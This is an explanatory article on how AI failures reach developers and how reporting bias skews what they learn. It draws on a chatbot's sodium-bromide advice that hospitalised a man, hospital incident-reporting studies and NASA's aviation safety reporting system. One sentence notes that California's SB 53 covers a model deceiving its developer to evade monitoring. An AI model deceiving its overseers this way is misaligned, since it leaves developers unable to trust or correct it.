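# Who Reports AI Failures, and How Reporting Bias Distorts What Developers Learn

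## How does a failure become a report, and where does bias enter?

AI failure reporting is the process by which news of an AI system's mistakes reaches people who can correct them. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, test them before release, but tests cover only the problems someone thought to test for. After release, developers depend largely on reports from users, journalists, staff, researchers who look for flaws (some of them for pay), deployers that put a system to use with customers, patients or employees, and, more recently, AI systems themselves. Each source misses some failures and reports only some of those it notices, so the reports developers receive are a skewed sample. Reporting bias is the distortion that arises when the chance that a failure is reported depends on what kind of failure it is, whom it affects or when it happens.

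### The basic terms

*His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His delusion was caused by sodium bromide, which he had been using in place of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He spent three weeks in hospital.

A *failure* is an occasion on which an AI system did something it should not have done, whether or not anyone noticed. An *incident* is a failure that harmed someone or something. If ChatGPT offered sodium bromide as a substitute for salt in food, the failure happened when the answer appeared, and it became an incident when the user developed bromide poisoning. A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, as would be the case if another user had received the same answer but asked a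 pharmacist before ordering.

*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, which here means the number of conversations in which people ask a chatbot about cutting down on salt. The *failure rate* is failures divided by exposure. A *reporting channel* is any route by which news of a failure reaches people who can act on it, such as a feedback button, a bounty programme, a database or a regulator's form. *Reporting probability* is the chance that a failure of a given kind, once it has happened, is reported through a given channel. The bromide answer had some chance of reaching a medical journal once it had put a man in hospital, but very little chance of reaching the developer through a thumbs-down button, because a user who follows bad advice has nothing to complain about at the time. A developer has a *blind spot* when the reporting probability is so low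 that the developer does not know the failure matters.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and scope. The bromide case passed all six, but a similar case could have dropped out at any of them.

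Detection requires that the harm occurs and that someone could notice it. Acute psychosis is hard to miss. A wrong answer that makes a rash last a week longer is not, and the person reading it may see nothing amiss. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as answers from doctors. *But it sounded confident* found more alert readers, who often, though not always, identified inaccurate chatbot advice as incorrect. Both studies asked people to judge an answer placed in front of them, which is probably more scrutiny than most answers get at home. Software can watch too, but not for everything. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. (Engineers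 use that term for service faults, whether or not anyone came to harm.)

Attribution means recognising the harm as an AI failure. The man's doctors saw paranoia and hallucinations, and then a toxic level of bromide, none of which suggested that a chatbot was involved. If he had not told them where he got the idea, his chart would have recorded only a poisoning.

Then a record of the failure has to exist and survive. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that the doctors had no access to the conversation log, so the chatbot's exact wording is unknown. The hospital's chart documents the harm but not the chatbot's failure, which leaves a developer little to reproduce or correct. Keeping more logs would help, though Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging what users type raises privacy concerns.

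Disclosure depends on someone with the record choosing to share it. In this case, the doctors wrote it up for a medical journal. Doctors on a busier ward would have treated the patient without publishing the case, and a company that feared a lawsuit might not have disclosed it.

Capture is the step where the database records what others have disclosed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166* is based on the published case report. If nothing had been published, the database's volunteer contributors would have had nothing to submit.

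The last filter is scope, which varies with the definition used. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as well as harm, so it could take the near miss at the pharmacy. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential danger a "hazard". Sidhu and colleagues compare these definitions with two laws. The European Union's AI Act includes serious harm to a person's health in its definition of a "serious incident" but leaves out near misses. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, would not count even the poisoning, because its "critical safety incidents" are events such as a catastrophe, or a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. SB 53 does cover a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially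 raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt.

Mengesha and colleagues' funnel describes reporting to public databases, but reports made through a developer's own feedback button go through much the same stages. The user must notice the error, blame the model rather than the question, and bother to press the button. Someone at the company must then read the report and have a category to put it in.

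### The losses multiply

Disease reporting also loses cases at successive stages. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, give an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and the health service reports 55% of those who do. Only 29.7% of infections are reported, so 1,000 reported cases represent about 3,400 infections. With six filters that each let half the cases through, one case in 64 would be reported.

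Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases of visibility, detection, disclosure incentive, media salience, geography and language, and victim voice also compound across the stages, making some kinds of failure likelier to be reported than others. They place a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States among the likeliest. They place a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country among the least likely, because no claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the operator eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. This ranking is the researchers' judgement and is not based on measured probabilities, but it agrees with what people who work with the records find. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that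 slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a discrete event to report, and that its own data probably under-count them.

### One count, three unknowns

The link between what happens and what a developer sees fits on one line:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions; the actual number in any month will vary around it. If reports of wrong medical answers double, twice as many people may have asked medical questions, the model may have become twice as error-prone, or a newspaper story may have taught users what to look for. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about incident databases, whose raw counts combine how likely people are to report harm, how much systems are used, and how often each use causes harm.

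A developer can measure exposure by counting its own conversations, but it is harder to separate how often failures occur from how often people report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied city residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees and broken streets. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. The researchers proved that an analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from data on reported problems unless the analyst also uses repeat reports of the same problem.

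### Why uneven reporting is worse than low reporting

A hypothetical chatbot has a million conversations. It gives an offensive reply in 100 of them, and users report 20% of those. It gives a subtly wrong medical answer in 1,000, and users report 0.5% of those.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive reply | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Subtly wrong medical answer | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

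The developer sees four reports of offensive replies for every report of a wrong medical answer, although there were actually ten wrong medical answers for every offensive reply. A team that prioritizes by the number of reports will work first on the rarer problem, which is very likely also the less dangerous one.

If users report both kinds at the same low rate, say 2%, the developer expects 2 reports of offensive replies and 20 of wrong medical answers. It misses 98% of the failures but can still tell which kind is more common and by what ratio, because uniform under-reporting shrinks every count by the same factor.

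Uneven reporting reverses the order of two failures only when the rarer one is more likely to be reported, by a factor larger than the difference in frequency. Here offensive replies are a tenth as common as wrong medical answers but 40 times as likely to be reported, so the order flips. If users caught 3% of the wrong medical answers, the developer would expect 30 reports of them and 20 of offensive replies. The order would then be correct, but a tenfold difference in frequency would appear as a ratio of only 1.5 in the reports. A fortyfold gap in reporting can build up from modest differences. Over six filters, an offensive reply need only be about 1.85 times as likely as a wrong medical answer to get through each.

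Under-reporting causes some problems even when it is uniform, if counts are small. If each kind of failure has a 0.1% chance of being reported, the developer can expect only one report of a wrong medical answer from the million conversations, and has a better than one-in-three chance of receiving none.

Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) identifies which forms of under-reporting matter when comparing drugs by their reported side effects. The usual measure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a report on one drug mentions a given reaction by the same odds for other drugs. A general reluctance to report cancels out of this ratio, as does a tendency to report new drugs more than old ones or deaths more than mild stomach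 trouble. The ratio is still distorted by under-reporting specific to a *combination* of drug and reaction. For example, doctors rarely report hair loss from chemotherapy, because everyone expects it and the treatment is necessary, but they report it relatively often for an antifungal that many patients take to improve the look of their nails.

The result carries over to a chatbot. Suppose a new version gives 2,000 wrong medical answers per million conversations where the old one gave 1,000, and offensive replies stay at 100. If reporting habits don't change, medical reports rise from 5 to 10 while offensive ones stay at 20. The developer still ranks the two problems in the wrong order, but correctly sees that one of them has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same property when they prefer trends to absolute numbers, since stable biases cancel out when periods are compared. But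 if the new version also writes more persuasively, so that users report only 0.25% of its medical errors, the developer receives 5 reports, as before, and misses the doubling. A change in the model can alter both the failures and people's ability to notice them, so developers need to check with each release whether the bias has stayed stable.

Such reversals also happen in practice. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* compared hospital incident reports with a review of the charts of patients who had died. Problems of diagnosis and assessment made up 0.8% of the incident reports and 16% of the problems found in the charts. Part of that gap must come from the choice of charts, since patients who die are not typical, but patient mix alone probably doesn't explain a twentyfold difference.

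### Why hospitals and aviation

That comparison was possible because outsiders can search hospital charts for harm that nobody reported. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did this nationally for *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Reviewers first identified harm among older and disabled patients on the public Medicare programme, and the office then asked hospitals whether their own systems had captured it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 harm events were missing from the hospitals' systems and it was unclear whether another 16% had been captured, so the systems captured between 35% and 51%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, so these events were lost because of how people recognised and defined harm, before anyone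 would have filled in a form.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since April 1976 and holds over 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Many of these reports concern near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near-miss reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to draw lessons for AI incident reporting.

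One weakness of the comparison is that the people in a position to report differ. In February 2026 pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers filed at least 8,174 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received. They are trained, and they know what a normal flight looks like and where to find the form. Many people who encounter an AI failure are customers, who often asked the AI a question because they did not know the answer, or bystanders, such as a borrower refused a loan, who may never learn that a model was involved. All 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came to light through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none through a child's own account. Sidhu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that reports from the people affected are the only source of information on some diffuse harms, which neither developers nor deployers can detect.

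Chatbot users may have more in common with city residents who report a fallen tree than with pilots. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at three times the rate of those in Queens, and that reporting rose with a neighbourhood's income and its share of college graduates. If chatbot users behave the same way, developers will hear most about the failures that affect well-off and educated people.

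## In hospitals, who files reports, and what do the reports leave out?

Hospitals usually let any staff member file an incident report, a short account of something that went wrong or nearly did. They use "incident" more broadly than the definition above, to include near misses and errors that harmed nobody. Pennsylvania runs the largest patient-safety database of its kind in the United States, and its hospitals and other facilities filed 326,672 reports in 2025. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, found that 4.0% of these described serious events. The total was 3.6% higher than in 2024, but the preliminary rate for hospitals fell slightly, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient-days. Kepner and Jones caution that such changes may come from variation in reporting rather than a broader shift.

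Reporting rates also vary widely between hospitals. Milch and colleagues analysed 92,547 reports from 26 acute-care hospitals and found rates from 9 to 95 per 1,000 inpatient-days. Some hospitals treat sicker patients, but it is hard to believe that one made ten times as many mistakes as another. This matters in England, where regulators have used reporting data to assess hospitals. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) set out to test that practice in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*.

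### Nurses file most of the reports

In *Rates and types of events reported to established incident reporting systems*, Nuckols, Bell and colleagues (2007) examined a representative sample of 1,000 reports filed in 2001 at one academic and one community hospital. Nurses had filed 89%, physicians 1.9% and other staff 8.9%. Later studies found less extreme splits. Doctors filed about 8% of the reports in *Significance of incident reports by medical doctors for organizational transparency*, a study of a hospital that collects more than 10,000 reports a year. In *Differences in Safety Report Event Types Submitted by Graduate Medical Education Trainees*, Cohen, McLean and colleagues (2020) counted 1,535 reports over 12 months at an American children's hospital. Nurses wrote 752, doctors in training 161, and attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge of patients' care) 14.

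Hospitals employ more nurses than doctors, and nurses spend more hours at the bedside, so they would file more reports even if both groups were equally willing. Each group's share of reports therefore doesn't show how likely its members are to report an incident. *How often do doctors report serious clinical incidents* partly dealt with this by counting only harm that doctors were likely to notice, from moderate injury to death, at two British NHS hospitals between 2011 and 2019. Doctors still reported far less than the severity of the harm would suggest, especially those below the senior grade of consultant. At one hospital, these more junior doctors reported two deaths in six years. That looks very low, although we can't tell from reports alone how many avoidable deaths they saw. One of the hospitals had stored no incident data before 2017, so the study has less data than its dates suggest.

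Doctors can report much more than this when they have a convenient channel. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* (Okafor, Doshi and colleagues, 2015) describes a web form built for doctors and other providers in two emergency departments. Reports rose from 81 in 2009, the form's first year, to 561 in 2012, or from 0.07% to 0.44% of visits. Faculty physicians filed 60% of the 2012 reports. Errors are unlikely to have increased sixfold in three years, so most of the rise probably came from staff reporting a larger share of them.

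Nurses file more reports than any other group, but many nurses file none. In *Patient Safety Culture*, a study of hospital nurses, as many as 82% said they had reported nothing in the past year. In interviews, nurses said that the form was long and that they had little time to fill it in. Some did not know the system existed. Nurses also tended not to report mistakes that had done no serious harm or that a colleague had made, so near misses are likely to be scarce even in nurses' reports.

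### Different staff report different failures

Who files a report matters because nurses and doctors notice different failures. Nuckols and colleagues found that only 16% of the reports in their sample concerned care by physicians. The sample included many falls and errors in giving drugs, far fewer incidents in surgery, and only a handful involving high-risk procedures such as endoscopy or placing a central line (a tube into a large vein). Yet other research had found that operating rooms were among the places where most harm occurred. Physicians are probably better than other staff at recognising physicians' errors, so when they don't report them, errors in procedures and prescribing tend to go unrecorded. Hospitals had also set up these reporting systems to limit lawsuits, which gave them less reason to look for such errors.

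Cohen and colleagues compared the content of reports by role. The table gives shares of each group's own reports.

| | Doctors in training | Nurses | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 161 | 752 | 237 |
| Patient harmed | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Near miss ("good catch") | 12% | 14% | 46% |
| Access to care or transfer between teams | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Diagnosis or treatment | 7% | 1% | 0% |
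| Ordering or prescribing a drug | 7% | 3% | 52% |
| Fall | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The doctors in training reported events that were more severe than those nurses or pharmacists reported, and a larger share of their reports concerned diagnosis and transfers. They move between wards and often between hospitals, so they see the problems that arise when one team hands a patient to another. Nurses filed 32 reports about access and transfers and trainees filed 28, although trainees filed only about a fifth as many reports overall. Without the trainees, the hospital would have had only slightly more than half of its 62 reports on access and transfers.

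Other staff can sometimes report prescribing problems that doctors don't. Pharmacists filed 122 of the 162 reports about ordering or prescribing, while trainees filed 11, presumably because pharmacists check prescriptions as part of their job. Those checks would also explain why nearly half of the pharmacists' reports were about near misses. But nobody routinely checks diagnoses in this way, and only 8 of the 1,535 reports (about 0.5%) concerned a mistaken one. The share was similar in the hospital reports described earlier, although patients' charts there revealed far more such problems.

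What people report varies even within one profession. At one hospital, 20% of reports from first-year paediatric trainees, who enter most of the orders, were about ordering errors, compared with 3% or 4% of those from more senior trainees. The numbers are small, with only 25 reports from the first-years. The hospital rewarded trainees for reporting and had a trainee safety council that reviewed their reports, so trainees elsewhere probably report less.

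Reports from people without clinical training tend to contain fewer safety incidents. In *Patient safety incident capture resulting from incident reports*, Reznek, Kotkowski and colleagues (2015) had reviewers assess 363 reports sent to an emergency department over 18 months. The reviewers found a safety incident in 44% of the reports from healthcare providers and in 10% of those from others. The study does not show that a department short of time could safely ignore the second group, because it did not measure whether clinicians would have reported the same incidents anyway. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to prioritize reports from specialists over complaints from the public.

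### What staff did not report

The US health department's inspector general has twice compared patients' charts with hospitals' own incident reports. The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Physicians reviewed the charts and found 302 harm events. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events, and their incident reporting systems had captured 40 of the 293 (14%). Nurses had reported 31 of those 40.

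Severity made no detectable difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The type of harm mattered more. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall is sudden and easy to recognise, whereas an infection develops over days. Some hospital administrators told HHS OIG that this imbalance in reporting could draw resources towards preventing falls and away from slower problems such as blood clots.

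The administrators also explained why staff had not reported the other 253 events. For 62% of all events, they thought staff had not seen anything reportable, for example because there was no visible error or the harm was an expected side effect. For another 25%, they said staff commonly reported such events but had not done so this time. Reporting those events would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%, which still leaves most of the harm unreported. The administrators were making informed guesses about two years after the events, and their colleagues may have had other reasons.

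The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018. As described earlier, hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 harm events in this study. Besides the 46% of missed events that staff had not regarded as harm, Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists 20% that staff found hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease and 4% where the harm appeared after discharge. For a further 16% (18% according to Fierce Healthcare), recording the event was not standard practice, and several hospitals required reports only of serious injury or death. Hospitals conceded that they should have captured just 8% of the missed events, so better compliance with their existing rules would capture few of them.

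Hospitals were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures than other harm, which fits with how few such reports appeared in the 2001 sample. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events, compared with 46% at other hospitals. The inspector general suggested that this might be because teaching hospitals provide more complex care.

### Whether hospitals improved

The share of harm that hospitals missed fell from 86% in the first study to 49% in the second. Maxwell (2025) wrote in a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, that this "suggests improvement". HHS OIG's overview page, *Adverse Events*, is more guarded, calling the new results similar to those of more than a decade ago and adding that hospitals "may have improved".

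The guarded reading is better because the two studies measured slightly different things. The 2012 study classed every event as captured or not captured, with no category for unclear cases. If the 16% of events that were unclear in the later study are counted as missed, the share that hospitals missed fell from 86% to 65%. The later study also counted more ways of finding harm. The 2012 study covered incident reporting systems, including specialised ones that tracked infections or medication errors, and treated record review as a separate method. The later study covered incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals found 54% of the captured events through record review and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients.

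Hospitals may well know about more of the harm they cause than they did in 2008, but the figures are little evidence that staff have become much more willing to report it. A hospital can raise its capture rate by searching records while its nurses and doctors report as before. Estimates made on other bases can look worse. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, estimates that hospitals miss over 85% of harm.

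Hospitals do not always learn from the events they capture. The inspector general had enough information about 48 captured events from 2018. Hospitals investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to changes such as new training or closer monitoring.

### Harm that staff regard as normal

All these percentages depend on what the reviewers called harm. A commentator at RACmonitor, a site about hospital billing and compliance, objected that in the vast majority of the inspector general's cases, the patient suffered a well-known side effect of appropriate treatment. One patient could not swallow after a stroke and received a feeding tube, then inhaled fluid and developed pneumonia. The commentator argued that calling this "harm" implies that the people providing care were at fault.

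The objection has some merit. The inspector general counts harm from medical care whether or not anyone made a mistake, and reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the events in the 2018 sample. Many of the events were therefore not failures in the sense used here, so the 49% that hospitals missed is not an estimate of the share of failures that went unreported. In principle, the missed events could all have been among the 57% that were not preventable, though that is very unlikely.

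Hospitals still have good reason to count expected harm. The unreported events of 2008 included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. Bleeding is a known risk of these drugs, but a hospital that does not record such deaths cannot tell whether its doses are too high or its patients bleed more often than patients elsewhere. A hospital also has to investigate harm to establish whether it was preventable, and an investigation needs a report to start from. AI developers can have the same problem. Users who expect chatbots to sometimes invent references have little reason to report another one, so the developer may not notice if the rate goes up.

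### Reports to outside authorities

Hospitals must report some kinds of serious harm to an outside body, and Maxwell checked whether they did. Of the 94 events from 2018 that hospitals had captured, 15 fell under the reporting rules of a state or of the federal agency that runs Medicare. That agency can cut payments to hospitals that do not routinely report certain kinds of harm. Hospitals had reported 5 of the 15 events: 4 of the 9 infections covered by federal rules and 1 of the 8 events covered by state rules. (Two events fell under both.) Two of the events that hospitals did not report to states had contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient had waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue.

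These hospitals had already detected the harm, so the failure was in reporting it. Maxwell thinks confusion about the criteria probably contributed. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Some hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event, and Maxwell counted those events as unreported. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, but the earlier study also found underreporting. Of its 293 events, 35 met state requirements for reporting, and hospitals had reported 3. In that study, though, hospitals had failed to identify most of the reportable events.

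Hospitals also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 captured events to outside groups so that others could learn from them. In total, the inspector general could confirm that 12 of the 266 events, fewer than 5%, had been reported outside the hospital. This count excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which federal law keeps confidential. An outsider relying on external reports would have seen far fewer events than the hospitals, which had not captured all of them either.

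### What patients know and report

Patients could supply some of the missing reports, since they are present for all of their care and may notice harm after they go home. Some of the reporting systems in the 2012 study accepted reports from patients and families, and 40 of the 189 hospitals had a system for tracking patients' complaints. Yet no patient or relative reported any of the 40 events that the reporting systems captured. Nurses reported 31 and other staff reported 9. Patients may have noticed harm and complained without their complaints entering the system that the safety team reads.

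Many patients may not know they have anything to report. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* notes that hospitals told patients about only about a third of the harm events in the 2018 sample. A patient who develops an infection may think it is bad luck or part of the illness, much as staff often did.

National averages could also hide differences between groups of patients. If staff were slower to recognise or report harm to patients of a particular race, or to patients who did not share their language, counts of incident reports would make those patients look safer than they were, and the overall capture rate would not show the gap. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare reports with chart reviews separately for each group. Even that might understate the gap, because a chart contains only what staff wrote down, and a symptom that a patient cannot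 explain to a nurse may never be recorded.

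## What do aviation's protected reporting systems capture, and what do they still miss?

Hospital staff report mostly to their own employer, but people in American aviation can also report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA (2026) traces this arrangement to a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

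America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely if NASA received the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

### How NASA handles a report

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers (who plan and follow flights from the ground), and anyone else may report an actual or potential safety problem. Reporters write their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.

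NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are processed. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clarify details. They combine reports about the same event into one record, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and destroy the originals. The analysts are former controllers and mechanics and current or former pilots, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. But once the identifying details are gone, nobody can ask the reporter more questions.

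Only some reports reach the public database. In 1998, NASA received 34,348 reports and its database recorded 8,402 incidents, according to Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*. The numbers differ partly because several people can report one incident, but analysts also choose which reports to include. They include every report they code as a near mid-air collision or a loss of control (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*), so the database probably makes flying look more dangerous than the full set of reports would.

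ASRS does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. NASA passes them, with the reporter's name, to the FAA and to accident investigators or the Justice Department. ASRS therefore collects mainly near misses and lesser failures, and other agencies investigate the crashes.

### What the waiver encourages people to report

The FAA will not use an ASRS report to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same violation from another source, such as a controller. In that case the reporter can ask for a waiver. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

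- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

In one report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot flying up the Californian coast tried at least four times to reach air traffic control by radio and got no answer. The pilot descended to pass beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey, turned to follow the shoreline, and strayed into that airspace for about a minute, but no controller called. If the FAA later found out, a timely report could save the pilot's licence. In return, NASA learned about an error that perhaps nobody else had noticed, and about radio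 reception that had been poor on that stretch of coast for years.

The waiver also affects which failures NASA hears about. It helps licence holders most when they have broken a rule by accident and think the FAA might find out. It does nothing for a mechanic who notices a colleague's bad habit, or for a pilot with a recent violation on record, though that pilot may be more likely than most to make another mistake. Someone who broke a rule on purpose gets no protection from penalties, but can still report in confidence unless the violation was a crime.

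Pilots understand the incentive, and AVweb's *NASA Forms* discusses the form under the heading "Get Out Of Jail Free?" Connell found that more than a third of the problems coded in the database between 1988 and early 1999 involved failure to follow a clearance, regulation or published procedure. The waiver may have attracted these reports, but the figure is weak evidence of that because such violations may simply be common. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their own culpability, but describes this as increasingly the exception. An AI reporting scheme that copied the waiver would probably also attract reports of violations that a regulator might discover anyway.

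Many people also report without having broken a rule. In the newsletter that carried the Monterey pilot's report, a controller described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on its approach to Teterboro, near New York, and begged for "any entity that cares about safety" to review the procedure.

### Who files the reports

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026.

| Reporter | Reports | Share |
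|---|---|---|
| Airline and air-taxi pilots | 5,792 | 48% |
| Flight attendants | 2,022 | 17% |
| General aviation pilots (mostly private and corporate flying) | 1,896 | 16% |
| Military and other | 1,218 | 10% |
| Controllers | 432 | 4% |
| Dispatchers | 343 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 289 | 2% |

The shares were similar in April, for which NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) lists 9,881 reports. However, dispatchers filed only 175 that month, about half as many as in June.

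Most of these people reported to their employer first, although ASRS is known for its independence from employers. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that of 126,000 aviation reports a year, airlines forward 107,100 (85%) from their own reporting programmes. Reporters file another 18,660 on NASA's website and 240 on paper. The breakdown by occupation may therefore partly reflect which companies forward reports, and from which of their staff.

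The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine distributions or trends. NASA does not investigate most of the reports, and awareness of the system and motives for using it vary between occupations. The number of reports also depends on how much flying there is. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, probably because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

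People still read such counts as measures of safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* covers a separate programme for charter operators. The programme received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, fewer than the year before. The foundation calls the fall an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures are working. It also plans to check for "Reporting Fatigue", which would lower the count without improving safety.

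The FAA considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards. The number of reports hardly matters for that purpose, because one careful report can be enough to get a problem like a charting error fixed. In 2023 NASA alerted the FAA that a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and arranged to correct the charts.

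### Under-reporting by occupation

In *Whether Report?*, Norman, an airline pilot and researcher, tried to estimate how much aviation workers other than pilots under-report. In 2022 NASA received an average of 4,732 reports a month from pilots, 384 from controllers, 207 from maintenance workers and 160 from dispatchers. After adjusting for the size of each group, Norman put under-reporting at roughly 50% for controllers, 96% for maintenance workers and 32% for dispatchers.

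Norman does not state what these percentages are relative to, but the baseline is most likely the number of reports per pilot. If so, the estimates imply about 6 pilots for every controller, 0.9 for every maintenance worker and 20 for every dispatcher. In an earlier presentation in *Whether Report*, Norman (2021) put the number of American dispatchers in 2019 at 2,745. The ratios would then imply about 55,000 pilots, 9,000 controllers and 60,000 maintenance workers, which are believable numbers for commercial aviation.

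If that is right, the 96% means that maintenance workers file 4% as many reports per head as pilots do, not that they leave 96% of failures unreported. The true share of unreported failures could be higher, since pilots don't report everything either.

The comparison also assumes that people in each occupation encounter about the same number of reportable events, which is doubtful. A controller handles many flights in a shift and might see more events than a pilot does. Thirty or more technicians can work on one aircraft during heavy maintenance, and a mistake may not show until long after the aircraft has left the hangar.

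Maintenance workers would still appear to under-report even if this assumption were badly wrong. If they encountered only a tenth as many reportable events per head as pilots, their under-reporting relative to pilots would still be about 60%. It would disappear only if they encountered a twenty-fifth as many. The estimate for dispatchers is much more sensitive to the assumption, because the gap would disappear if they encountered a third fewer events than pilots. The estimate for controllers could be too high or too low. Their gap would disappear if they encountered half as many events as pilots, but would grow from 50% to 75% if they encountered twice as many.

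Another weakness is that Norman could count only reports that reached NASA. The FAA treats individual airlines' reporting figures as protected data, so a mechanic whose employer kept the report in-house would appear not to have reported at all. Still, the maintenance gap is so wide that it is hard to explain without substantial underreporting. In Norman's interviews, maintenance workers and controllers also described their programmes as more punitive than pilots described theirs.

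### What changed when controllers got their own programme

According to Connell, controllers' numbers were low because they faced different disciplinary measures from pilots and had less to gain from the waiver. The FAA later set up a separate channel for them, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). A contractor receives the reports and sends them to local committees, which investigate and resolve them. NASA has also received copies since November 2009.

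Rosenkrans reports that between 2001 and 2011 controllers never sent NASA more than 1,689 direct reports in a year. In 2010, NASA received 8,474 reports through ATSAP. Direct reports fell to 56 in 2011, so some controllers had switched to ATSAP, but switching could explain only a small part of the rise. ASRS's director estimated that controllers' share of NASA's intake grew from about 1% to about 10%. The number of problems controllers saw is very unlikely to have suddenly grown fivefold.

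Controllers also reported problems that pilots were badly placed to notice. They reported 23 of 201 safety issues that led NASA to send out an alert bulletin in 2011. These 23 included radar data that did not appear on screen, false alarms from a system that monitors runways and taxiways, and departure routes with confusingly similar names. When the FAA introduced new software for controllers, they reported faults early.

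Along with the new channel, ATSAP brought a labour agreement, different rules on confidentiality and punishment, and committees that could act on a report. Because all of these arrived together, it is impossible to tell from the figures which of them persuaded controllers to report. The change also looks more sudden in NASA's numbers than it was, because they exclude any reports controllers made to ATSAP before November 2009.

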